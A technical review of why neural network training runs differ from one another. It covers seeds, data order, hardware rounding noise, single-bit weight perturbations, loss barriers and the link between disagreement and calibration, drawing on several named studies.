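Jordan repeated the experiment with far more runs, 4,000 per condition. The training program had three seeds, for initialization, data order and augmentation, and was deterministic when all three were fixed. Varying only the order seed kept the same set of augmented images but changed their sequence.

The outcome depended on the length of training:

- After 1 epoch, varying all three sources gave a spread of 1.33 points. Each source alone gave 25–40% less variance, which corresponds to a spread of about 1.03 to 1.15 points.
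- After 4 epochs, all three gave 0.45 points and initialization alone gave 0.38.
- After 64 epochs, all three gave 0.160 points and initialization alone gave 0.158.

With 4,000 runs, each 64-epoch figure has an error of about 0.002 points, so the last two are statistically indistinguishable. Jordan found the sources roughly equivalent in training runs of 32 epochs or more, but in runs of under 16 epochs, each source alone produced less variance than all three together.

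The three sources interact strongly even within the first epoch. If their effects were additive, each would account for a third of the variance on average, but each alone produced at least 60% of it. Further training removes most of the remaining difference between varying one source and varying all three.

### Evidence for a dominant source

The clearest contrary result comes from Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 five times per condition. They generated the cropped and shuffled images in advance and stored them, so "data order" in their experiment covers both shuffling and augmentation. On CPUs, where rounding does not vary, they measured these rates of disagreement:

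| What varied | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Initialization and data order | 7.96% |
| Initialization only | 7.87% |
| Data order only | 5.74% |
| Nothing | 0% |

Initialization alone produced nearly all of the disagreement, and data order alone produced about 72% of it. On GPUs, disagreement was 7.73% when only initialization varied, 5.85% when only data order varied, and 3.7% when only rounding varied. Even with just five runs, the estimates vary by only about 0.2 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap of roughly two points between initialization and data order. The experiments also used five different fixed values in each condition, so the result does not depend on a single starting point.

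*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) also separated the effects of initialization and shuffling, and found that initialization contributed more to the differences between runs' predictions. Shuffling had a larger effect at higher learning rates. Runs with the same starting weights and mini-batches always gave the same predictions on a TPU, Google's training chip, but slightly different ones on a GPU.

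Jordan cites *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) for the opposite ranking, with data order ahead of initialization, but the paper describes initialization as "on par with the visit order". Across several tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues changed the seed of each source of randomness 200 times while keeping the others fixed. The largest source of variance was drawing a new training set from the available data, which the other groups did not test. Initialization generally produced less than half as much variance. Drawing a new training set changes the recipe itself, so its large effect doesn't contradict Summers and Dinneen's findings, and the parity between initialization and data order supports them.

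Morin and Willetts argued in 2020 that GPU rounding contributes more to the variation between runs than the initialization and the order of the mini-batches. They based this on 100 runs of a 50-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, 50 with the same seeds and 50 with different ones. The spread with the same seeds was 74% of the spread with different seeds for accuracy, and 87% for loss.

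That conclusion assumes that the effects of the sources add up. GPU noise was present in both groups, so Morin and Willetts never measured what the seeds do alone. Seeds alone might also have produced nearly all of the spread, as they did for Summers and Dinneen. With fifty runs per group, each ratio has an uncertainty of about 14%, so the 87% is compatible with no difference. The printed spreads of accuracy, 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points, are also about ten times those in comparable experiments. The values printed for the loss, 0.0030 and 0.0035, would be typical for accuracy, so the two columns may be swapped.

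### Hardware noise and the seeds

Zhuang and colleagues sorted the sources of randomness into algorithmic noise, which is everything a seed controls, and implementation noise, which is variation in rounding. They trained ten networks with each kind of noise alone and ten with both. One experiment trained ResNet-50, a larger residual network, on ImageNet, a dataset of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Disagreement was 14.89% with algorithmic noise alone and 14.68% with implementation noise alone. Combining the two added little or nothing, and they suggest that the total has an upper bound.

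Their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of a spread. Algorithmic noise alone produced spreads of 0.13, 0.19 and 0.05 points on three GPU models, and implementation noise alone produced spreads of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.13. The gap was clearer for a three-layer convolutional network that reached only about 62% accuracy. On the P100 GPU, its spread was 0.41 points with algorithmic noise, 0.31 with implementation noise and 0.83 with both.

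Zhuang and colleagues also found that shuffling can change a network's predictions through rounding alone. They trained small networks on TPUs with all 50,000 training images in a single batch and changed only the order of the images within it. Every step used the same images, but the runs made different predictions because the chip added the images' gradients in a different order, which changed how the sums were rounded.

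Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, compared 16 ordinary runs with 16 fixed-seed runs for six networks and many versions of the software. The largest spreads they found for three deep networks hardly depended on the seeds:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary runs (points) | Fixed seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
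| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In the fixed-seed runs, image order may vary as well as rounding, because programs that load images in parallel can deliver them in a different order even with a fixed seed. What Pham and colleagues count as implementation noise would then include some shuffling.

LeNets, much smaller networks from the 1990s, behaved differently. On handwritten digits, the spread for LeNet-1 was 2.6 points in ordinary runs and less than 0.1 with fixed seeds. Four of the 16 ordinary runs of LeNet-5 ended below 20% accuracy, which Pham and colleagues attribute to unlucky starting weights. Unlike rounding, initialization can prevent these networks from learning at all.

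In a survey of 901 researchers and developers by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that training could vary even with every seed fixed.

### The cost of removing hardware noise

Zhuang and colleagues measured how much extra GPU time deterministic training took in TensorFlow 2.4.1. On a V100 GPU, it took 1% longer for MobileNet, a small network, and 85% longer for the larger VGG-19. The slowdown also depended heavily on the size of the convolution filters. In a six-layer test network with 7 by 7 filters, deterministic training took 7.5 times as long as normal training on the P100, from 2016, but about twice as long on the newer T4. Zhuang and colleagues report the P100 result, their worst case, as an overhead of 746%, but they count normal training as 100%, so the extra time is 646%. Deterministic training is slower because it limits the software to a few algorithms, which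 may not be the fastest for a given layer.

These figures are from older hardware and software, and more recent PyTorch tests mostly show far smaller overheads. However, removing rounding differences does little to reduce variation between runs while the seeds still vary. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that controlling randomness is worthwhile only if every source is controlled.

### Training length, learning rate and choice of measure

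Much of the conflict between these results disappears if the sources' contributions don't have to add up to 100%. Morin and Willetts showed that rounding alone can produce most of the variation, but initialization alone could also produce most of it. This doesn't explain why Bhojanapalli and colleagues and Fort and colleagues found less variation from data order than from initialization, or why small networks varied less from rounding than from the seeds.

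Training length is the best-supported explanation for why some experiments find that the sources of randomness have equal effects and others don't. Different starting weights put two runs far apart from the beginning, a different shuffle separates them gradually, and rounding starts with a tiny difference. If training amplifies each difference up to a common limit, short or stable training will leave the smaller ones below it. Initialization should then have the largest effect, followed by data order and then rounding. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured this ranking on GPUs, at 7.73%, 5.85% and 3.7%. Jordan's training runs were also short enough to show the effects before they become equal. Fort and colleagues trained two of their three CIFAR-10 networks for 40 epochs or less, while Summers and Dinneen trained for 500.

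Training length may not fully explain Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results, though. Their networks reached about 91.7% accuracy, higher than ResNet-14's 90.0%, so they were not obviously undertrained. Repeating their experiment at several training lengths would show how much length matters.

The learning rate is a weaker explanation for a gap between the effects of shuffling and initialization. A lower rate makes the initial effect of a different shuffle smaller, which fits the observation by Fort and colleagues that shuffling matters more at higher rates. But when Summers and Dinneen lowered the maximum rate from 0.40 to 0.20 and 0.10 in 500-epoch runs, no gap appeared. At the three rates, disagreement was 10.6%, 11.0% and 11.6% from shuffling alone, and 10.7%, 11.0% and 11.7% from initialization alone. A low rate may delay the point at which the two effects become equal, but 500 epochs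 were enough to reach it in this recipe.

Measuring only accuracy can hide a difference between sources. In CPU experiments by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, the spread of accuracy was nearly the same with initialization fixed (0.11 points) as with everything varying (0.12 points), but disagreement was lower, at 5.74% instead of 7.96%. Jordan's three-seed experiment and the work of Pham and colleagues both rely on accuracy, which is a reason for caution about them. The choice of measure cannot explain why Bhojanapalli and colleagues reached a different result from Summers and Dinneen, who found the sources equal in disagreement as well.

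### Language models

The evidence that all sources of randomness are equivalent comes mainly from image classifiers, plus one small recurrent language model. Summers and Dinneen left transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to future work. Sweeney's fine-tuning experiments tested the effect of data order on a small language model but did not compare it with the other sources. Fine-tuning is usually short and starts from already trained weights. In Jordan's experiments, the sources still differed when training was short, so the equality found in long CIFAR-10 runs may not carry over to fine-tuning.

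## Why a tiny change early in training leads to different final weights

Rounding differences alone affected the final network nearly as much as a new seed, which changes every starting weight or every mini-batch. This suggests that the size of the first difference hardly matters. Summers and Dinneen tested this with the smallest change a computer can make to a weight.

### Changing one weight by one bit

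In one experiment, ResNet-14 was first trained on CIFAR-10 in fully deterministic mode. The training was then repeated with everything the same except one randomly chosen weight in the first layer, which was moved to the next number that the 32-bit format can store. Such a change could turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

After one epoch, the two networks had accuracies of 25.74% and 25.56%, a gap of 0.18 points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two epochs and to 10.42 points after three, when one network had reached 41.27% and the other 30.85%. Accuracy rises steeply at this stage, so a network that is slightly ahead can briefly look much better. By the end of training the gap had shrunk to 0.12 points, but the networks' test losses, 0.352 and 0.343, still differed by about 18 million times the original change to the weight.

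A single pair could be a fluke, so Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks, each with a one-bit change to a randomly chosen weight. The spread of accuracy was 0.21 points, compared with 0.26 when every source of randomness varied, and averaging two networks gained 1.82 points in both cases. They made the same comparison for other networks and found these rates of disagreement:

| Network and dataset | One-bit change | All sources |
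|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| One hidden layer (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| One hidden layer (fully connected), CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |

In the linear classifier, the weights stayed extremely close to those of the unchanged run throughout training, and the finished networks made the same prediction for every test image. With one fully connected hidden layer, a one-bit change caused nearly as much disagreement between runs as usual. It caused only about half the usual amount in the network with a convolutional hidden layer and in the small network for handwritten digits. Summers and Dinneen suspect that the strength of the effect depends on a combination of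 the model, the dataset and the degree of overfitting.

In the deeper networks, the different sources of nondeterminism have similar effects because any source that changes even one weight leads to at least this much variation.

Summers and Dinneen also tried to make training less sensitive by varying momentum from 0 to 0.999, using the Adam optimizer, capping the size of the gradient, and averaging gradients over nearby weights. None of these reduced the variation, so neither momentum nor an occasional huge gradient can be the main cause.

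Jordan repeated the experiment with a larger change, multiplying one random weight by 1.001. This changes the weight by only 0.1%, but for a weight of 0.0067 it is more than 10,000 times the one-bit change. After 128 epochs, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. In short training runs, the small change led to 7.0–7.5% disagreement, compared with about 8.5% for different seeds, so it needs time to take full effect. Replacing only the first mini-batch had a similar effect, as did computing only the first step in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic. Leaving one image out of the training set is a small change of the same kind.

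### How repeated updates enlarge a difference

A change to a first-layer weight slightly changes that layer's output and therefore the input to every later layer. This also changes the gradients of other weights, so the difference spreads through the network within a few updates. Whether the difference then grows or shrinks depends on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss.

A single weight with a quadratic loss shows how. Let the loss be $L(w)=\tfrac12 h(w-w^*)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $h(w-w^*)$. If one run is at $w_t$ and another at $w_t+\delta_t$, subtracting one update from the other gives

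$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t-\eta h\,\delta_t=(1-\eta h)\,\delta_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_t=(1-\eta h)^t\,\delta_0.$$

Each update multiplies the difference by $1-\eta h$. With a learning rate of 0.1, three values of the curvature give three kinds of behaviour:

| Curvature $h$ | Factor per step | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | halves at every step |
| 25 | −1.5 | grows by 50% and changes sign at every step |
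| −2 | 1.2 | grows by 20% at every step |

The difference grows if the curvature is above $2/\eta$, which is 20 here, because each update overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. It also grows if the curvature is negative, because $w^*$ is then a maximum and two runs near it move apart as they descend.

Growth of this kind is fast enough to explain the one-bit result. A difference of $5\times10^{-10}$ that grows by 20% per step exceeds 0.001 after about 80 steps, and one epoch of ResNet-14 has 98 steps. Even at 1% per step, the difference would exceed 0.001 after about 15 epochs.

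Linear classifiers are stable because their cross-entropy loss has no negative curvature anywhere, so with a small enough learning rate no factor in the formula is larger than 1 in size. In a network with a hidden layer, the output depends on products of weights, which gives the loss negative curvature in some directions.

For a whole network, the difference is a vector and the Hessian $H_t$ replaces $h$. To a first approximation,

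$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta_t,\qquad \lVert\delta_T\rVert\;\lesssim\;\lVert\delta_0\rVert\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert I-\eta_tH_t\rVert,$$

where $\lVert I-\eta_tH_t\rVert$ is the largest factor by which step $t$ can stretch a vector. If these factors stay above 1, the bound grows exponentially. It is only an upper bound, because the difference may not point in the direction that stretches most.

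Mini-batches can make a small difference between two runs grow even where the average loss is stable. Suppose a weight's curvature is 2 on half of the mini-batches and 30 on the other half, and the learning rate is again 0.1. The average curvature is 16, so each step on the whole dataset would multiply the difference by −0.6 and shrink it. Each mini-batch step instead multiplies it by 0.8 or −2, so one step of each kind makes it 1.6 times as large.

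The average of $\ln|1-\eta h|$ over the mini-batches, about 0.23 in this example, is a Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic growth rate of a small difference. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) presents a theorem that, under a regularity condition, a global minimum of the training loss is locally stable for stochastic gradient descent if this exponent is negative and unstable if it is positive. The theorem applies only near a minimum, and a network at the start of training is far from one.

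Rounding errors can grow in the same way. *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis* reports experiments where errors in the last bit caused about as much variation in accuracy as the usual randomness of stochastic gradient descent. The paper also analyzes a one-layer convolutional network and finds that training is stable only when the learning rate and weight decay meet certain conditions. Otherwise, training is unstable, but only in limited regions of weight space and for a limited number of steps.

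### Where the linear picture fails

The factor $1-\eta h$ is constant only if the loss is quadratic. In a neural network, the curvature $h$ changes as the weights move, so a difference that grows at first may later level off or shrink.

*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) uses a simple loss, $V(w)=w^4/4-w^2/2$, with minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. Its curvature, $3w^2-1$, is −1 at the maximum and 2 at the minima. With a learning rate of 0.1, a small difference between runs therefore grows by 10% per step near the maximum and shrinks by 20% per step near a minimum.

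Two runs that start at 0.00001 and −0.00001 separate exponentially for more than 100 steps and end at 1 and −1. If they start ten times further apart, they reach the same two points about 24 steps sooner. Runs that start at 0.00001 and 0.00003 first drift apart, but then both end at 1. The final distance is 2 if the runs start on opposite sides of the hilltop and 0 if they start on the same side. Under the linear formula, it would be proportional to the initial distance.

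Kwok and colleagues found that real networks also depart from the linear formula. They trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks that differed only by one small change to the weights. The distance between the two networks' weights did not grow exponentially over training, and it followed almost the same curve whatever the size of the change.

Jiménez-González and colleagues found that tiny changes to a network's weights can grow exponentially during training. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to recognize handwritten digits, using the whole dataset for every update so that nothing in the training was random. At a learning rate of 10, changes of at most $10^{-8}$ to each weight grew exponentially for about 30 updates and then levelled off. The average exponent over 50 starting points was 0.68, so the changes nearly doubled with each update. They did not grow exponentially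 at small learning rates.

The two findings may be compatible. Kwok and colleagues trained for 25,000 steps, so they could easily have missed an exponential phase of 30 updates, and most of their initial changes were also much larger. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell, including the architecture, the learning rate and the use of mini-batches.

Lowering the learning rate to avoid this growth could slow training. In the digit network, training reached 90% accuracy soonest at a learning rate of about 7.5. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that this was also the rate at which small differences began to grow from nearly every starting point.

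### Loss barriers

The distance between two networks does not reveal whether they ended in the same low-loss region. The loss barrier tests this by moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measuring how far the loss rises on the way:

$$B(w,w')=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w'\big)-\alpha L(w)-(1-\alpha)L(w')\Big].$$

The last two terms give the straight line between the losses at the two endpoints, so a barrier is a rise above that line. In the two-minimum example, the loss is −0.25 at both minima and 0 at the hilltop, so the barrier is 0.25. If the loss curves upwards everywhere, as it does for a linear classifier, the barrier is zero.

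When the barrier is about zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. Researchers usually take this to mean that both networks lie in the same low-loss region, although the straight line between them covers only a small part of the loss landscape. Even when the barrier is high, a curved path of low loss can still connect the networks, and earlier studies have found such paths between independently trained networks.

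### When ResNet-20 becomes stable to training noise

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to find out when training settles on a region. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different shuffles and augmentations. They measured the classification error at 30 points on the line between the finished networks. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, they counted the network as stable from step $k$.

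Copies that separated at the start of training had a high barrier. Midway along the line between them, the error rose to the level of random guessing (90% on CIFAR-10). ResNet-20 became stable at about step 2,000 of 63,000, or 3% of the way through training. VGG-16, a larger convolutional network without shortcuts, became stable 1.5% of the way through. Stability took longer on ImageNet, about 20% of training for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3, another large network. Only a small network for handwritten digits was stable from the start.

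Copies that separate later also have less time to move apart, which alone could explain this result. Frankle and colleagues checked this by training the copies for the full length after the split, restarting the learning rate schedule. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the result depended on the network's state at the split rather than on the remaining training time.

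### The spawn-and-perturb experiment

In that experiment, the copies receive different mini-batches at every step after the split. Kwok and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of a single change, so they gave both copies identical training:

1. Train a network for $t$ steps.
2. Make two copies and add a small perturbation to the weights of one.
3. Finish training both with the same mini-batches, the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
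4. Compare the finished networks by weight distance, loss barrier and internal representations.

Without a perturbation, the two copies ended up identical, which confirmed that nothing else varied. Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of perturbation. One follows the gradient of an extra mini-batch, and the other is random noise in all directions. They scaled both relative to the size of the starting weights.

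A perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier at the end. Changing a single weight was also enough, even though the change was well below the rounding noise of ordinary GPU training. Both kinds of perturbation caused high barriers, so the direction hardly mattered.

This sensitivity fell quickly. The same perturbations caused much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125 of 25,000. By the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10% still produced a barrier. Kwok and colleagues also tracked the barriers during training and found that, like the weight distance, the barriers did not grow exponentially.

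In Frankle and colleagues' experiment, training becomes stable later, at 3% of the way through instead of 0.5%, partly because different mini-batches keep pushing the copies apart after the split. Kwok and colleagues directly compared a single perturbation with continuing noise and found that the single perturbation caused lower barriers.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, 2025) found a similar early phase using perturbations of size $10^{-7}$. In VGG-16, a perturbation led to a substantial barrier only if it came within the first 2,500 steps, about 4% of training. For ResNet-20, they place the transition between steps 100 and 500, under 1% of training. Around the same time, the path of the weights changes direction and the network's response to small weight changes begins to settle.

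### Width, depth, warm-up and pretraining

Wider networks vary less between runs, but a tiny change still causes nearly as much variation as all sources combined. Summers and Dinneen trained versions of ResNet-14 with between one eighth and eight times the usual number of channels. Disagreement from all sources fell from 40.8% in the narrowest network to 3.8% in the widest. With a one-bit change as the only source, it fell from 38.0% to 3.8%. Wider networks are also more accurate, which limits how much they can disagree, so width itself may not explain the whole drop.

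The most stable architecture that Kwok and colleagues tested was an 8-layer residual network, twice as wide as their ResNet-20 and with a similar number of weights. They changed width and depth together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. *A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) gives more direct evidence on depth. At a learning rate of 5, a one-layer network trained stably, but a three-layer network had bursts of instability. Instability in one layer can spread to others, so a deeper network has more places for it to start.

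Warm-up, a gradual rise of the learning rate at the start of training, also helps. It keeps the learning rate low during the most sensitive steps, so $1-\eta h$ stays closer to 1. Kwok and colleagues found lower barriers when they lengthened the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training. Combining the longer warm-up with the wide, shallow network lowered barriers more than either did alone, but perturbations at the very start still produced barriers.

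Kwok and colleagues report in their main text that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but in their appendix they report the opposite for both. Their experiments therefore do not settle how batch size or weight decay affects stability.

Pretraining on another task can make a network far more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late stage of pretraining, perturbations of up to 1% left no measurable barrier.

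Although the fine-tuned networks were in one connected region, their weights still moved apart and were as sensitive to tiny changes as before. A perturbation of 0.001% at the start of fine-tuning led to a final distance of 39.4, and one of 1% led to 40.4. Making the initial change a thousand times larger barely affected the final distance, which again contradicts the linear formula.

More pretraining doesn't always make a network more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint had the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also sometimes reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suggest that these models may have overfitted to their pretraining data, but did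 not test this.

### Randomness that begins late

Later randomness still affects the result, even if the first few percent of training decide which region a network reaches. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of ResNet-14 identically up to a chosen epoch and varied a seed only from then on. When the first 50 of 500 epochs were identical, final accuracy varied nearly as much as with randomness from the beginning. The spread declined only gradually as they moved the starting point later.

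Fifty epochs are 10% of training, well past the 3% at which ResNet-20 became stable in the experiment by Frankle and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a barrier of zero means only that the loss stays low between two networks, not that the networks make the same predictions.

Suppose a network computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and chooses class A if the result is positive and class B otherwise. In every training image, $x_2$ happens to be zero, so the training loss doesn't depend on $w_2$. Networks with weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have the same training loss, as does every network whose weights lie on the line between them. On a test image with values (0.2, 1), the first network outputs 0.7 and chooses class A, while the second outputs −0.3 and chooses class B.

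Deep networks have many directions in weight space along which the training loss barely changes, because they have far more weights than training examples. ResNet-18, for example, has about 220 weights for each CIFAR-10 training image. Runs can disagree without ending in separate low-loss regions. Even the linear classifiers, whose loss has only one such region, disagreed when every source of randomness varied.

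In an appendix, Frankle and colleagues report that, for the deep networks they studied, two copies differed on roughly the same number of test images whether the copies separated before or after the network became stable. In two variants with gentler learning rates, that number fell gradually for the latest separations. The distance between the copies' weights shrank steadily the later they separated, but it was still far from zero at the separation time where the barrier disappeared.

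In networks from which Frankle and colleagues had removed most of the weights, stable copies did agree more than unstable ones. They cut ResNet-20 to about 17% of its weights and trained copies of what remained. Unstable copies disagreed on about 1,100 test images, and stable ones on about 350. The stable copies' higher accuracy explains only part of this drop, because disagreement also fell from 50% to 21% of the maximum that the copies' error rates allowed.

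The effect of late randomness also depends on whether it is a single change or continues to the end of training. Jordan changed one weight at different points in training, and the later the change, the less the finished networks disagreed. Zhou and colleagues also found much less disagreement when the perturbation came after the early phase. In both experiments, the two networks saw the same images after the change. In the late-onset experiment, the networks instead received different mini-batches or augmentations for the remaining 450 epochs. Within a stable region, one small disturbance has little effect on the networks' answers, but hundreds of epochs of different updates still lead to different answers.

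A defender therefore does not need to keep the early part of training secret. If an attacker obtained the network's weights a tenth of the way through training, but not the later shuffles, the network they trained from those weights would probably differ from the defender's on nearly as many images as an ordinary retrained copy would.

### Reordered neurons

Some of the distance between two networks may come only from the order of their neurons, which doesn't affect the function a network computes. In the earlier example, swapping two neurons turned the weights (1, −1, 2, 3) into (−1, 1, 3, 2). Halfway between the two, the weights are (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5), and the network outputs zero for every input because the weights into both neurons are zero. A high barrier can therefore separate two networks that behave identically.

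Alignment removes this effect by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before measuring the barrier. In the example, swapping the two neurons back makes the weight vectors equal, so both the distance and the barrier fall to zero. For real networks, Kwok and colleagues used an approximate search called weight matching.

The reordering algorithm did not lower the barriers between the ResNet-20 networks. It lowers barriers somewhat between networks with different random starting weights, so its failure here suggests that differences in neuron order were not the main cause of the barriers. This is plausible because both copies began with their neurons in the same order, though a better ordering than the one the algorithm found might still lower the barrier. In the BERT models and image transformers, the algorithm left the neurons in their existing order.

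Differences in behaviour provide stronger evidence, because reordering neurons cannot change a network's answers. ResNet-14 networks that disagree on 10.6% of test images after a one-bit change must compute different functions. Kwok and colleagues also used a measure that ignores neuron order to compare the outputs of the last residual block in ResNet-20 networks, and found larger differences after earlier and larger perturbations. Averaging the outputs of a perturbed and an unperturbed network improved accuracy more when their internal representations were less alike.

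## How often two runs give different answers for the same input

Summers and Dinneen found that two runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gave different answers for 4.8% of the test images, or about 480 of 10,000. Accuracy varied much less, with a spread of 0.18 percentage points, which means the number of correct answers typically differs by only about 20. The difference is small because there are almost as many images that only the first network gets right as images that only the second gets right.

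Two runs disagree more often when the network is less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement rate was 6.6% for VGG-11 (a convolutional network without shortcut connections), 10.7% for ResNet-14 and 20.1% for ResNet-6. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it was 20.7%, more than four times its rate on CIFAR-10, although accuracy varied even less between runs on ImageNet.

### A minority of images causes most of the disagreement

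Each ResNet-18 run misclassifies about 510 of the CIFAR-10 test images. One run can be right and the other wrong only on the 480 images where their answers differ, so both must be wrong on at least $(510+510-480)/2=270$ images. The same images tend to be difficult for both runs, since they would share only about 26 errors if each run's mistakes fell on random images.

An image's difficulty can be expressed as $p$, the share of runs that classify it correctly. Two independent runs differ in correctness if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. The entropy

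$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

measures how unpredictable the outcome is, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The first two images below are from the 60,000 runs by Jordan, and the other two rows are for comparison:

| Image | Runs that are right | Chance that two runs differ in correctness | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 776 | 36.2% | 46.2% | 0.944 |
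| Number 796 | 60.7% | 47.7% | 0.967 |
| Fairly easy image | 90% | 18% | 0.469 |
| Very easy image | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.011 |

Whether a new network classifies image 776 or 796 correctly is almost a coin flip. A new network gets image 776 wrong 63.8% of the time, while it gets the very easy image right 99.9% of the time. Not knowing the seed therefore makes a network's answers hard to predict only on images like 776 and 796. The table covers only correctness, but two runs can also disagree by giving different wrong answers.

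Another of Jordan's figures shows how rare such images are. If the images' outcomes are independent, the variance of accuracy over $n$ images is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that a run classifies image $i$ correctly. Jordan put the measured rates into this formula and got a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points. The average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ must therefore be $10{,}000\times0.00145^2\approx0.021$, whether or not the outcomes really are independent. Two runs differ in correctness on twice that fraction of the images, or about 4.2%. If every image had the average accuracy of 94.42%, the figure would be 10.5%.

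This average also limits how many images can have unpredictable outcomes. If between 10% and 90% of runs get an image right, the probability that one of two runs gets it right and the other gets it wrong is at least $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$. Since the average over all images is 0.042, at most $0.042/0.18\approx23\%$ of them can be this unpredictable. On the remaining 77% or more, over 90% of runs have the same outcome, usually a correct answer.

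The unstable parts of the data also seem to be mostly the same whichever source of randomness varies. In *Uncertain but Useful*, Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2025) studied FastSurfer, a network that assigns each small cube of a brain scan to a brain region. They retrained it with 15 seeds, keeping the order of the data fixed, and then separately with a tiny random rounding error added to every arithmetic operation. They measured how much each region varied by how well its outlines from different networks overlapped. The regions that varied most under new seeds were largely those that varied most under rounding errors, with a rank correlation of 0.877. The seed runs used GPUs, so rounding may have varied in them too, but Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues doubt that this changed the regional pattern much.

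### Class-wise calibration

The disagreement rates of 4.8% for ResNet-18 and 10.7% for ResNet-14 are close to the two networks' error rates, 5.1% and 10.0%, though disagreement could have been anything from zero to twice the error rate. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal observed in 2020 that disagreement nearly equals the error rate when two networks train on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues found that this is still roughly true when the networks share a dataset and differ only in their seeds, and proved that it follows from a property called class-wise calibration.

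For an image $x$ and a class $c$, let $q_c(x)$ be the probability that a run of the recipe assigns $x$ to $c$:

$$q_c(x)=P_{h\sim\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{A}}}\big(h(x)=c\big).$$

The recipe is class-wise calibrated if, for every class $c$ and every value $q$,

$$P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(y=c\;\big|\;q_c(x)=q\big)=q.$$

For example, of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", exactly 30% must be cats. The condition applies to the share of runs that choose a label, not to the probabilities that a single network outputs. Averages over many runs tend to be well calibrated, even though a single network is usually overconfident.

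### Why calibration makes disagreement equal the error rate

Suppose that, for each of 100 images, 70% of runs answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog". Two runs disagree on each image with probability $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$, so they disagree on 42 images on average. If the training recipe is calibrated, 70 of the images show cats and 30 show dogs. A run misclassifies each cat with probability 0.3 and each dog with probability 0.7, so it makes $70\times0.3+30\times0.7=42$ errors on average.

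The general proof has three steps:

1. *Disagreement.* Two independent runs both assign $x$ to class $c$ with probability $q_c(x)^2$. They disagree with probability $1-\sum_c q_c(x)^2$, which equals $\sum_c q_c(x)\big(1-q_c(x)\big)$ because the $q_c(x)$ add up to one. The expected disagreement is therefore $\sum_c E\big[q_c(1-q_c)\big]$, where $E$ is the average over images.
2. *Error.* If the true class is $c$, a run is wrong with probability $1-q_c(x)$. The expected error is therefore $\sum_c E\big[\mathbf 1\{y=c\}(1-q_c)\big]$.
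3. *Calibration.* Take all the images for which $q_c(x)$ has the same value $q$. By calibration, a share $q$ of them belongs to class $c$, so the average of $\mathbf 1\{y=c\}(1-q_c)$ over this group is $q(1-q)$. This is also the group's average of $q_c(1-q_c)$. The two expressions agree in every group and for every class, so the expected error equals the expected disagreement.

When calibration holds, the true label behaves like the answer from one more run, so a network's answer differs from the true label as often, on average, as it differs from a retrained copy's answer.

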